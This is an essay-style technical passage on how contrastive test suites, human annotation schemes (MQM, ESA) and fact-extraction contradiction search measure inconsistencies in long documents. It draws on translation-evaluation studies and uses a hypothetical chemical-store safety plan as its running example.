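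Ma and colleagues checked whether the gains mattered to readers. For English–Russian, professional translators rated the best model with context significantly higher than the sentence-by-sentence model on passages from the suite, but no system clearly beat the others on ordinary subtitles. But for English–German news, raters preferred the model with context in 62% of comparisons and the sentence-by-sentence model in 33%. The model with context had also scored higher on ContraPro, 81% to 50%, but lower on BLEU. A contrastive suite can thus identify the better system for ordinary text, but its accuracy figures don't predict how large the difference will be.

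### Building pairs from the safety plan

The gap between how a model scores text and what it writes matters less here than in translation, because an auditor only needs to know whether a detector can recognise a faulty plan. The advice to use machine-written text still applies, because the detector will be used on plans written by language models.

Each pair is two copies of the 60-page plan that differ in only one detail in a later passage. To balance the pair, the evaluator builds a reversed pair, in which a different earlier passage makes the other version correct. The night-work ban was originally in the company's instructions, so the evaluator has to add it to the plan to control how far it is from the shift.

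| Pair | Earlier passage | Later passage, correct copy | Later passage, faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure limit | The limit is 80 bar | 80 bar | 85 bar |
| Reversed | The limit is 85 bar | 85 bar | 80 bar |
| Leak test | Every tank will undergo a leak test | Describes tank 7's test | Leaves out tank 7's test |
| Reversed | Tank 7 is out of service and must not be tested | Leaves out tank 7's test | Describes tank 7's test |
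| Shift time | No work between 22:00 and 06:00 | Starts at 11:00 | Starts at 23:00 |
| Reversed | Work only between 22:00 and 06:00 | Starts at 23:00 | Starts at 11:00 |

Without the reversed pairs, a detector could pass by flagging every shift that starts at 23:00, or the shorter of two plans. With them, a detector that uses only the later passage gets one of the two pairs right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. A stricter measure counts a case only if the detector gets both pairs right. On this measure, that detector would score 0 and random guessing would score 25%.

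The evaluator builds every pair with 1, 10 and 50 pages between the two passages, moving the other pages around so that the wording and total length stay the same. All three distances should have the same mix of errors and figures, or the results could mislead as ContraPro's did. The pages in between should not repeat the limit, the promise or the rule. Müller and colleagues found that models with one sentence of context did better than expected on more distant nouns, which they attributed to pronouns in the intervening sentence that revealed the gender. Similarly, a second mention of 80 bar on page 40 would make the tested distance much shorter than 50 pages.

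Position can also distort the comparison. When two passages are 50 pages apart, the earlier one has to be near the start of the plan and the later one near the end. If a detector reads the beginning and end of a document more reliably than the middle, it might do better on passages 50 pages apart than on passages 10 pages apart. The evaluator can check this by spreading the closer pairs across the start, middle and end of the plan.

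The detector has to examine each copy separately. If it received both at once, it could find the only difference and search for whatever conflicts with it, which is much easier than auditing a single plan. An LLM judge could instead rate each copy's consistency from 0 to 100. The evaluator would treat the lower-rated copy as the judge's choice and count a tie as half a correct answer.

Plotting accuracy against distance for each type of error then shows how far apart two passages can be before the detector stops connecting them. A program that reads the plan in blocks of five pages might do well when the passages are 1 page apart but would fall to 50% accuracy at 10 and 50 pages, like the translation model that read one previous sentence. A detector that extracts every pressure limit into a list might be equally accurate at all three distances on that error and still fail on the missing test.

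Small differences between points on the curve may be due to chance. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points. Because the same pairs appear at every distance, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which Lupo and colleagues used to compare models. It uses only the pairs whose result changed. Suppose the detector gets 30 pairs right at 1 page but wrong at 50 pages, and 12 pairs wrong at 1 page but right at 50, so its accuracy falls by 9 points. The test statistic is (30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 7.7. If distance made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so they should come from many different plans.

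A contrastive test suite covers only the error types the evaluator thought to include, and it does not show how often they occur in real plans. Suppose a detector picks the faulty copy in 95% of pairs with a wrong pressure figure and 60% of pairs with a missing leak test. Its accuracy on a suite with equal numbers of each is 77.5%. If missing tests were nine times as common as wrong figures in real plans, its accuracy on that mix would be 63.5%.

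Choosing between two copies is also easier than auditing one plan, because the evaluator knows that exactly one copy has the added error. Suppose a detector reports 30 problems in every correct copy, all false alarms, and 31 in every faulty one. It would score 100% on the pairs, but an auditor with a single plan and a list of 31 problems could not tell from the count whether any were real. Measuring how many real errors a detector finds in a single document requires a different test, with planted errors.

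## Human error annotation

WMT scores automatic evaluators by how closely they match human annotators' judgments. If annotators have no way to record an error, an evaluator gets no credit for finding it. Translation researchers mostly use two annotation schemes, and both are better suited to recording the wrong pressure limit in the safety plan than the missing leak test.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

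Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a hierarchy of translation errors from which evaluators pick the categories they need. It came out of two EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for the WMT 2020 test sets and hired professional translators to check ten English–German and ten Chinese–English translations, including some written by humans.

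The translators could see the whole document but worked through it one segment at a time. They highlighted each error and gave it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (conventions such as date formats). They also chose a severity. A major error is a real mistake, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste. Each combination has a weight:

| Error | Weight |
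|---|---|
| Non-translation (a segment too garbled for separate marks) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over three translators. Each translator could mark at most five errors per segment and had to choose the most severe, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

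Suppose one segment of the translated safety plan has three errors: 85 bar instead of the 80 in the German, an awkward phrase, and the wrong style of quotation mark. A translator who marks all three gives it 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second translator misses the number and gives it 1.1, and a third marks only the number and gives it 5. The segment's score is the average, (6.1 + 1.1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4.07, which reflects both how bad the errors are and how many translators noticed them.

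Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The weights therefore don't measure harm, and five awkward phrases count as much as one wrong pressure limit. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" severity, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its meaning depends on context and annotators of general text would apply it subjectively. In a chemical store the context is known, so an auditor has good reason to restore it.

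MQM clearly improved the ranking of systems. One human German translation came last of ten in WMT's original ratings but third under MQM, behind two other human translations. Agreement between annotators was still moderate. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and lower agreement for schemes with only an overall score.

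The categories also change from one campaign to the next. *REBEAL* (2026), which compares WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2024, had to convert several sets of labels into one before counting errors. Only one release had a separate label for named entities, so errors in names can't be tracked across the three years.

### Error Span Annotation

MQM is expensive because it needs trained experts, who can cost twice as much as other translators or bilingual speakers. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler scheme in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA). The annotator highlights each problem in the translation and labels it major or minor, without assigning a category. Omissions are marked with a "missing" tag. With these marks in view, the annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100.

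Kocmi and colleagues preferred this score to a sum of penalties because a sum grows with the length of the text. If a segment with two major errors appears twice in a row, the total penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. A sum can also count one mistake twice. In one of their examples, a system confused two senses of "enter", which made both the German verb and its auxiliary wrong. The annotator marked each word as a separate error.

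To test ESA, two groups of annotators used it on 207 segments from each of 13 English–German translations, and a third group used MQM. ESA and the new MQM annotations each agreed with WMT's earlier MQM annotations about which system was better in 94.9% of the 78 pairs. But the two ESA groups marked only 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, and the new MQM group 0.53, while WMT's earlier annotators had marked 3.37. Annotators can rank systems correctly while missing most of the errors, provided they miss them about equally often in every system. This doesn't help an auditor who is checking a single plan, because there is no ranking to get right, only errors to find.

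Two other comparisons had similar results. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a separate group using ESA marked 52% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked, and the translators marked 65% of the errors that the ESA group marked. Almaghout and colleagues compared repeated rounds of ESA from WMT's 2025 campaign. Annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, but their agreement on which segments had no errors was only 0.47 F1. If one annotator marks no errors on a page, that is only weak evidence that the page has none.

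ESA is faster than MQM but still slow. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) timed ten bilingual annotators on 540 translations. With the paper's own annotation tool, also called Pearmut, the annotators took 124 seconds per item, or about 41 seconds for each error they marked. At that rate, one reading of the safety plan's 400 segments would take nearly 14 hours.

WMT has largely switched to ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for every language pair in the human evaluation except two, which kept MQM.

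### Several translations side by side

For 2026, WMT adopted a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators see several systems' translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested it with professional translators on ten Japanese translations of 38 English documents. Scores go up in steps of 5, and each range has a description. For example, 85 to 100 means "very good", with little or no proofreading needed.

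When annotators saw three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, but without a list of the true errors, nobody can tell whether they skipped trivial points or overlooked real mistakes. In a smaller trial with one translation on screen, clearer instructions and a tutorial raised the number of marked errors from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment.

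The instructions also tell annotators to check that technical terms and similar items are consistent across the document. But each document had only one to four segments of 10 to 120 words, so every document was shorter than two pages of the safety plan.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, re-counted the WMT26 annotations after entering the competition. The data cover 48 systems and contain 102,060 annotated items with 561,481 error marks, of which 49% are major. The category field is empty for every mark, so nobody can say how many concern inconsistency without classifying them. About one mark in eight (12.7%) has zero width, which means it covers no words and shows where text should be inserted.

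Rankings also depended on how Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores. Their own entry ranked 13th of 44 systems when all segments counted equally and 20th when all documents counted equally. The second method gave more weight to speech, where their entry was weakest, because each spoken document was a single segment while a software document could have up to 37. Human translators working from scratch ranked first under both methods.

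WMT26 came closer to a safety audit than earlier campaigns had in one respect. Systems received instructions with each text, such as using a formal tone or following a glossary, and WMT (2026) announced that ignoring them would count as a translation error. An annotator who had the company's instructions could likewise mark the 23:00 shift as an error.

### Long texts in one language

Three projects extended human annotation to long English texts written by models. Goyal, Li and Durrett built *SNaC* (2022) for summaries of books and film scripts, and it contains span annotations for about 6,600 sentences in 150 summaries. Crowd workers looked for breaks in the story, such as a character who appears without introduction, an abrupt change of scene or a statement that conflicts with an earlier one. *SNaC* is the closest of the three to the safety plan problem because its annotators compare parts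 of the same text with each other, though they still record each problem as a labeled span.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) is a set of guidelines for checking long summaries against their sources. Its main recommendation is that annotators judge each clause instead of the whole summary, which reduced the standard deviation between their faithfulness scores from 18.5 to 6.8 on one dataset. Judging only half the clauses saves money, and the scores still correlate well with those from judging every clause (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order).

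Sampling clauses works for scoring a document but not for finding its contradictions. If readers pick half of a plan's clauses at random and compare them only with each other, the sample will include both clauses in a given contradiction just a quarter of the time.

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines summaries of even longer sources, 26 recent novels. A program split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and people who had already read the books decided whether each claim was faithful. This cost about $5,200, or $200 per book and $1.65 per claim. Paying annotators to read the novels first would have cost far more. Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or a character's state, and readers usually had to reason across the story to refute them. An engineer who already knows the chemical store would have a similar advantage over a hired annotator.

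*Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) applies error spans to the related work sections of research papers. Its examples show that annotators can agree about a problem but disagree about which words to highlight. For an unsupported claim, some highlighted only "In contrast to most prior work", while others highlighted the entire sentence. In other cases, one annotator marked a problem and another marked nothing.

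### Why one highlighted span is not enough

For automatic evaluators, WMT defines an error span as a single unbroken sequence of characters in the translation, but a contradiction involves two separate spans. Suppose one annotator highlights "80 bar" on page 3 of the safety plan and another highlights "85 bar" on page 41. They have found the same error, but their marks don't overlap, so their F1 is 0. If a third annotator highlights both, the plan loses points twice for one mistake. Such mismatches may partly explain why Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.08 for inconsistency.

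In translation, the source shows which figure is wrong. Readers who have only the plan would have to guess which one to highlight.

Omissions are also hard to place. The "missing" tag works in translation because the annotator can see a source sentence with no counterpart, but the plan has no such sentence for tank 7. The tag could go after tank 6's test, before tank 8's or next to the promise in section 2, and three careful readers might each choose a different place. WMT's format for automatic evaluators is even coarser. It allows one omission value per segment (none, minor or major), so two missing tests in the same segment would look like one.

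The severity levels are also too crude. WMT calls an error major if it confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source, so a wrong pressure limit and a wrong room name are both major errors. When WMT converts an evaluator's marks into a score, it subtracts 10 points from 100 for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. A segment whose only error is the wrong limit would score 90, which is in the "very good" range of Zouhar and colleagues' scale. An annotator could give it a lower score, but there is evidence that ESA scores do not reliably reflect incoherence between segments either.

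### A form with linked spans

An annotation form for silent inconsistencies could keep the highlighted spans and severities of MQM and ESA and add what they lack. The form proposed below is untested.

Each entry links two conflicting passages. The reader copies the shortest conflicting phrase from each, with its page number. Either passage may come from outside the document, such as from the company's instructions. The reader then names the type of error and states which passage is wrong, or that this is still unknown. If a figure appears 19 times as 80 bar and once as 85 bar, the reader makes one entry and lists the other pages in a note.

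Severity depends on what someone might do after reading the text, so the annotator must write down that action first. An error is critical if acting on either of the conflicting passages could seriously hurt someone. It is major if it could lead to wrong or wasted work but not to serious harm, and minor if the person would do the same thing whichever passage they followed. Until the annotator knows which passage is wrong, they assume the more dangerous possibility.

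| | Pressure limit | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | Plan, page 3: 80 bar | Company's instructions: no night work |
| Second passage | Plan, page 41: 85 bar | Plan, page 52: shift starts at 23:00 |
| Type | Contradictory entity attribute | Violated stated constraint |
| Wrong passage | Unknown until someone checks the data sheet | Page 52, unless the company lifts the ban |
| Possible action | An engineer sets the relief valve 5 bar too high | A crew works at night despite the ban |
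| Severity | Critical | Major, or critical if the ban is a safety measure |

The missing leak test goes on a separate list of commitments. On a first reading, the reader writes down each promise and everything it covers. On a second, they note where the plan keeps it. Suppose the store has 12 tanks:

| Promise | Covers | Kept for | Not kept for | Possible action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
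| Section 2: every tank will undergo a leak test | Tanks 1–12 | Tanks 1–6 and 8–12 | Tank 7 | A crew fills tank 7 without a test | Critical |

Listing all 12 tanks before looking for the tests lets the reader see the gap at tank 7. The list may help people the way placeholders helped language models in AbsenceBench. The list could become very long, since a plan is full of small promises such as "see below for details", but readers could leave out a promise if breaking it wouldn't change what anyone does.

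An auditor would see the number of entries at each severity rather than a total score, and every critical entry would stay open until someone resolved it. An average would dilute serious errors, and a summed penalty would grow with the document's length.

### Testing the form

Evaluators would first have to check whether two people fill in the annotation form alike. They could give the same plans to pairs of readers and count two entries as a match if both passages in one overlap with those in the other, in either order. If one reader has ten entries, the other has eight and five match, the F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ (10 + 8) = 0.56. They could then measure agreement on type and severity within the five matches. This separates readers who find different errors from readers who find the same errors but classify or rate them differently.

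Krippendorff's alpha also has a version for annotators who choose their own spans, which *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses as a check on pairwise matching. This version does not account for links between spans, so here it could only test agreement on individual passages.

Agreement wouldn't show that the form helps readers find more errors. To measure that, evaluators could plant known errors in several plans and give half the readers ordinary ESA and the other half the form, with the same time limit. The form might record errors better without helping anyone notice them, and expert readers can miss most planted inconsistencies, as the two novelists in *Lost in Stories* did. The comparison should report missing tests separately, because the commitment list is the part of the form most likely to make a difference. WMT organisers have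 planted errors before, and some rows in the data that *REBEAL* examined record whether an annotator caught one.

A second reader, or a reader working from a program's suggestions, may also approve entries without checking them. Pearmut lets annotators start from spans that an automatic evaluator has filled in. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tests for over-reliance on earlier marks. The researchers chose stretches of one or two tokens that no annotator had marked, labelled them as major errors and mixed them with the marks of whichever annotator had marked the most errors. Evaluators could similarly add false entries to a completed form, for example by linking two figures that belong to different tanks, and count how many the second reader removes.

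Severity ratings need a separate test, with engineers as well as hired annotators. A translator can see that 80 and 85 bar conflict, but may not know what happens to a tank at 85 bar. If the two groups often disagree, an engineer would have to fill in the last two rows of each entry. This would make the audit more expensive, though the engineer would read only the entries, not all 60 pages.

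## Whether document-level evaluation registers inconsistency

WMT's annotators score one segment at a time with the rest of the document on screen. This is document-level evaluation only if they mark an error or lower a score when the segments don't fit together. Ahrii Kim's *Context is ubiquitous, but rarely changes judgments* (2025) gave reason to doubt that they do. Kim concluded from human evaluations that context is present throughout a text but seldom changes how people judge a translation. The texts may have contained few inconsistencies, or the raters may have missed them, or noticed them without changing their scores. To find out, researchers need documents that are certain to be inconsistent, which Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) created for *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*.

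### Building mixed documents

The experiment used 307 segments from 23 news, social media and literary documents in WMT's 2025 English–Korean test set. Nine machine systems and one human translated each segment. In a coherent document, all the segments come from the same system. In a mixed document, a program picks each segment's translation at random from the ten and keeps the segments in their original order. The layout and content stay the same, but terms, names and the level of politeness can change from one segment to the next. Korean marks politeness on the verb at the end of a sentence. In one social media passage, three consecutive sentences go from plain to formal to informal but polite.

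Ten professional translators, all native speakers of Korean, rated the translations with ESA, marking errors and scoring each segment from 0 to 100. Two raters judged each of the 3,070 translations in each of three conditions: alone, in a coherent document and in a mixed one. This gave 18,420 judgments. Raters were instructed to check that terms, names and politeness were consistent, and to mark any break and lower the segment's score. The instructions did not mention that some documents were mixed.

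The same translations appear in every condition, so only their surroundings differ. If raters penalise inconsistency, they should give mixed documents lower scores and mark more errors in them.

### How to show that two averages are the same

An ordinary significance test cannot show that mixing made no difference, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal one. An equivalence test instead assumes that a difference large enough to matter exists, and checks whether the data rule it out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure in which researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, called the margin. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference between the two averages. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can treat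 the averages as equivalent.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, gives an example in which the average moods of two groups differ by 0.32 points and the equivalence margin is 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. It is then inside the margin but excludes zero, so the difference is probably real but too small to matter.

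### What the raters recorded

Kim and colleagues set the margin at 3 points for scores and 0.5 for the number of errors per annotation. The averages were nearly the same in all three conditions:

| | Segment alone | Coherent document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors per annotation | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per annotation | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
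| Annotations marked error-free | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Time per segment | 76 s | 61 s | 56 s |

When Kim and colleagues compared matched scores from the same rater, coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower than mixed ones, with an interval from −2.05 to +0.04. The two conditions are therefore equivalent by the chosen margin of three points. That margin is generous, since the best machine system beat the second best by only 2.8 points in coherent documents. But the result doesn't depend on it, because even the upper end of the interval gives coherent documents an advantage of just 0.04 points out of 100.

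The error counts are less clear-cut. In matched pairs, raters marked 0.15 more errors per annotation in mixed documents (interval 0.05 to 0.25). The interval is within the margin but excludes zero, so raters probably did record some of the breaks. However, they made only about one extra mark for every seven segments, which is very little when most neighbouring segments come from different systems.

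The rankings of the translation systems are weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau and required a value of at least 0.667. The human rankings from coherent and mixed documents had a tau of 0.778, but the confidence interval, 0.539 to 0.911, extended below that threshold. They attribute the reversals to systems with nearly equal scores. That is true of GPT-4.1 and WENYIIL, which were 0.05 points apart in coherent documents, but their table also shows that IRB-MT led YOLU by 5.9 points in coherent documents and trailed it by 0.5 in mixed ones. The overall average can therefore stay the same while individual systems' scores change considerably, although some of those changes may be noise.

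### Which metrics could have reacted

Kim and colleagues also report that all 14 automatic metrics gave equivalent scores to coherent and mixed documents and ranked the systems identically. Six of these metrics score each segment without regard to the surrounding text, so mixing could not have affected their scores. Their unchanged rankings are therefore not evidence that document-level evaluation misses inconsistency.

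The other eight metrics use more than one segment at a time, but it is unclear what an unchanged ranking means for them. They give a mixed document one score, although several systems contributed to it. According to an appendix, this score cannot be divided among the systems without further assumptions, so most of these metrics are missing from the comparison with human rankings. The paper does not explain how systems were ranked by their scores for mixed documents.

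Average scores are better evidence because they don't have to be divided among systems, but some of the eight metrics were unlikely to register mixing. Mixing leaves intact most of the word sequences that d-BLEU counts, and doc-COMET, in its usual reference-based form, doesn't take the neighbouring translations as input. The whole-document version of xCOMET, a relative of COMET, processes only the first 512 tokens, and Kim and colleagues attribute its very low scores to this limit.

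The results for MetricX don't clearly show equivalence. For its two whole-document versions, the results table uses a margin of 3, but the appendix gives a margin of 0.5 for MetricX's 25-point scale. The intervals extend to about −1.3, so neither version would meet the criterion for equivalence with the smaller margin. MetricX counts errors, but Kim and colleagues reversed its sign to match the other metrics. They therefore interpret the negative differences as slightly better scores for mixed documents, whereas a metric sensitive to consistency should score those documents worse.

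The most informative result comes from FALCON, which gives a language model the whole document and nine discourse-related criteria. Its average scores for coherent and mixed documents differed by 0.04 points, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.77. An LLM judge can be given the full text and told to consider how it fits together, yet still score an inconsistent document the same as a coherent one. The model was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and a current one might do better.

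### Whether the readers or the form missed the breaks

To check whether the mixing was too subtle to notice, Kim and colleagues showed three researchers 102 pairs of passages. Each pair contained a coherent and a mixed version of the same six segments, and the researchers chose which one read like the work of a single translator, without knowing how the passages had been made. They chose the coherent version in 89 pairs, or 87.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The system that produced the coherent version had also contributed to the mixed one, so a difference in general quality probably doesn't explain the result.

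Kim and colleagues conclude that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". ESA has no field for judging how segments relate to each other. If three sentences use three levels of politeness, each may be acceptable alone, so the rater has no obvious reason to lower any one sentence's score.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The three researchers were not among the ten translators who rated the documents. They read short passages, saw both versions and knew they had to judge consistency. A translator who saw only the mixed version might have missed the breaks or thought them too trivial to mark. A better test would be to show the same ten translators one document at a time and ask whether a single translator had written it. If they could tell, the rating form would probably be the reason their ratings didn't reflect the inconsistency.

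Kim and colleagues also argue that raters did use context when it was coherent. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in scores from mixed documents, but only 20% in scores from coherent ones. Differences in strictness between raters may be a simpler explanation. One rater scored a whole coherent document in a single task, so a strict rater could lower the system's average for that document. In mixed documents, the same system's segments were scattered across several tasks and probably several raters, which would even out such differences.

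The study covers one language pair and one protocol. It did not test MQM with categories for discourse errors, which would at least give raters a label for an inconsistency. Mixing translations from different systems also changes the wording but leaves the facts the same. If several systems had each translated part of the chemical store's safety plan from German, a "relief valve" might become a "safety valve" on the next page, but 80 bar would not become 85 unless one of them made a mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether raters would miss a contradiction between two figures, which is more serious and may be easier to notice.

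### Similar results with planted errors

Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) tested metrics in *MetaDocEval* without dividing a score among systems. They planted inconsistencies in translations from English into French, Spanish and German, then measured how often each metric scored the original above the altered copy. The alterations switched between past tenses, replaced repeated words with synonyms, or swapped conjunctions for similar ones. Most of the altered sentences were still acceptable on their own. The metrics scored one, three, six or nine sentences at a time, and guessing would again give 50%.

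CometKiwi, which needs no reference, scored the original higher in 32% of the tense pairs when given one sentence at a time and 52% when given nine. For synonyms, its accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Added context therefore only raised its accuracy to about chance. Metrics that match words against a reference did much better on synonyms, with BERTScore at 79%, but they did so even when given one sentence at a time, where the inconsistency can't be seen. The reference contained the original wording in 56% of these cases and the synonym in only 4.5%, so their scores mostly reflected a match with the reference.

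Dahan and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics really captures document-level coherence. This may slightly understate MetricX, whose accuracy on tense rose from 67% to 74% with more context. Some of the planted changes are also barely errors, and a metric can reasonably ignore a different word for "before". But more context also made obvious errors count for less. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge using the small model GPT-4o-mini, rated the complete translation higher than one with missing sentences in 93% of cases when it scored three sentences at a time, but in only 75% with nine. Dahan and colleagues recommend scoring about three sentences at a time, which would not help detect a contradiction between pages 3 and 41.

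An overall score can also hide a translation model's failure to use context. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2025) gave nine language models and two conventional translation models altered or randomized context, since a model that uses context should react when that context is corrupted. They found that gains in document-level translation quality did not carry over to pronouns. An evaluator who saw only the overall scores could therefore wrongly conclude that a model that translates better also uses context better.

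### Asking about consistency directly

Evaluators who want to know whether a document is consistent should ask raters that question directly and give them a separate place to answer it. Telling raters to look for inconsistencies is probably not enough, since the raters of the mixed documents had been given that instruction.

The question should also be specific. Raters agreed little in early attempts to give a whole document a single score, and a general consistency score could have the same problem. For the safety plan, an evaluator could ask a reader or an LLM judge to list every pressure limit for each tank, with its page number, and say whether the figures match. The answer would include both 80 and 85 bar, and an auditor could check it in a minute.

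Nobody has shown how much such questions help when a reader has only one document. Kim and colleagues' 87.3% comes from a choice between two passages, so it doesn't measure how often readers would call a coherent document inconsistent. Evaluators could test this by giving the same readers consistent and inconsistent plans, one at a time, with and without the questions, and counting missed errors and false alarms. They should report the answers separately from any quality score, so that averaging doesn't hide them.

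## Extracting facts and searching for contradictions

A contradiction search lists what the safety plan states about every tank, person and room, so the evaluator does not have to guess beforehand that pressure limits, for example, are worth checking. A language model turns the document into short records, a program picks out pairs of records that might conflict, and the model judges whether each pair does.

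### From sentences to records

The first step is to split the text into claims, statements that someone could check separately. "Tank 4, which holds hydrogen, has a limit of 80 bar" contains two claims. The model also has to replace words whose meaning depends on neighbouring sentences, so "It must not exceed 85 bar" becomes "The pressure in tank 4 must not exceed 85 bar".

Next, the model works out which entity each claim concerns. The plan may refer to the same tank as "tank 4", "T-04" and "the hydrogen tank", and all three names have to lead to the same entry. The model then records the attribute, its value, when the value applies and where the claim appears:

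| Entity | Attribute | Value | Applies | Page | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 4 | Contents | Hydrogen | Always | 3 | "Tank 4, which holds hydrogen" |
| Tank 4 | Pressure limit | 80 bar | Always | 3 | "has a limit of 80 bar" |
| Tank 4 | Pressure limit | 85 bar | Always | 41 | "It must not exceed 85 bar" |

The program can compare numbers with simple arithmetic after converting the units (8 megapascals is 80 bar), but it needs a language model to compare descriptions and procedures. For each conflict, the program quotes both passages with their page numbers, so that an auditor can check it in a minute. It can also search the document for the two quotations, in case the model made one up.

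### The cost of comparing claims

A 60-page plan might contain 1,200 claims, which form 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs. If the claims are grouped by entity, and there are 100 entities with 12 claims each, every group has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs and the total falls to 6,600. Real groups are less even. If 300 of the claims are about the store as a whole, that group alone has 44,850 pairs, and the program would have to divide it further by attribute.

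False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. In *CLASH*, a study of contradictions in workplace policies and contracts (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds. At that speed, judging all 719,400 pairs would take about 30 hours, and judging only the 6,600 pairs within the groups would take about 16 minutes. A judge that wrongly reports a contradiction in one pair in a thousand would raise about 719 false alarms across all the pairs, but only about 7 within the groups.

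### Missed aliases and legitimate changes

If the program doesn't recognise "the hydrogen tank" on page 41 as tank 4, it splits the group of 12 claims into, say, 7 and 5, and skips 35 of the 66 comparisons. If the comparison of 80 with 85 bar is one of them, no later step can recover it. The opposite mistake, merging two tanks, makes their different limits look like a contradiction.

Comparing claims in pairs misses some contradictions. If the plan gives the store 12 tanks, with 5 in the north room and 6 in the south room, any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Promises need a different kind of check, because if the plan promises a leak test for tank 7 and never includes it, the missing test produces no record to compare.

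Sami and colleagues choose which clauses to compare by similarity of meaning instead of grouping them by entity. They searched 100 personnel policies from a local government, with 1,755 clauses and more than 1.5 million possible pairs. Their program represents each clause's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the clause only with the 25 most similar ones, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave or overtime, so a model first adds a sentence of context to it. In a second collection, 43 policies from a university, the added context raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct match among the 20 nearest clauses from 74% to 98%. In the local government's policies, it raised the share only from 80% to 81%. Having a model write a sentence that would contradict each clause, then favouring clauses similar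 to that sentence, raised the local government share further to 88%.

Legitimate changes cause false alarms. The plan might set tank 4's limit at 80 bar until engineers replace a valve in March and at 85 bar afterwards. The two claims conflict only if their periods overlap, so each record needs a time. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes a memory system for AI fiction writers that, when a fact changes, keeps the old value with the period in which it was true. It also stores characters' beliefs separately from the facts, so a character can look for a key in its old place without contradicting the story. An incident report needs the same separation if an operator misread a gauge.

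Circumstances matter as well as time, since a tank may have one limit in operation and another during a leak test. Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if both apply to some situation and no single course of action can satisfy both. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses a prompt that has language models apply a similar test, checking whether one person could assert both sentences about the same thing without contradicting themselves. The prompt also includes the rule "Prefer precision over recall", which a safety auditor should reverse.

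### ConStory-Bench and its checker

Much of the evidence on contradiction search comes from fiction. *Lost in Stories*, by Li and colleagues (March 2026), introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, created the prompts from existing stories in seven public collections. Of the prompts, 751 ask for a new story from a minimal setup, 432 for the continuation of an opening, 422 for the expansion of an outline, and 395 for the middle of a story whose beginning and end are given.

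The benchmark divides consistency errors into 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities |
| Setting | Core rules, social norms, geography |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities |
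| Narration | Perspective, tone, style |

In the safety plan, the contradiction between 80 and 85 bar would be a quantity error. The night shift is closest to a broken core rule, and the missing leak test is closest to an abandoned plot element.

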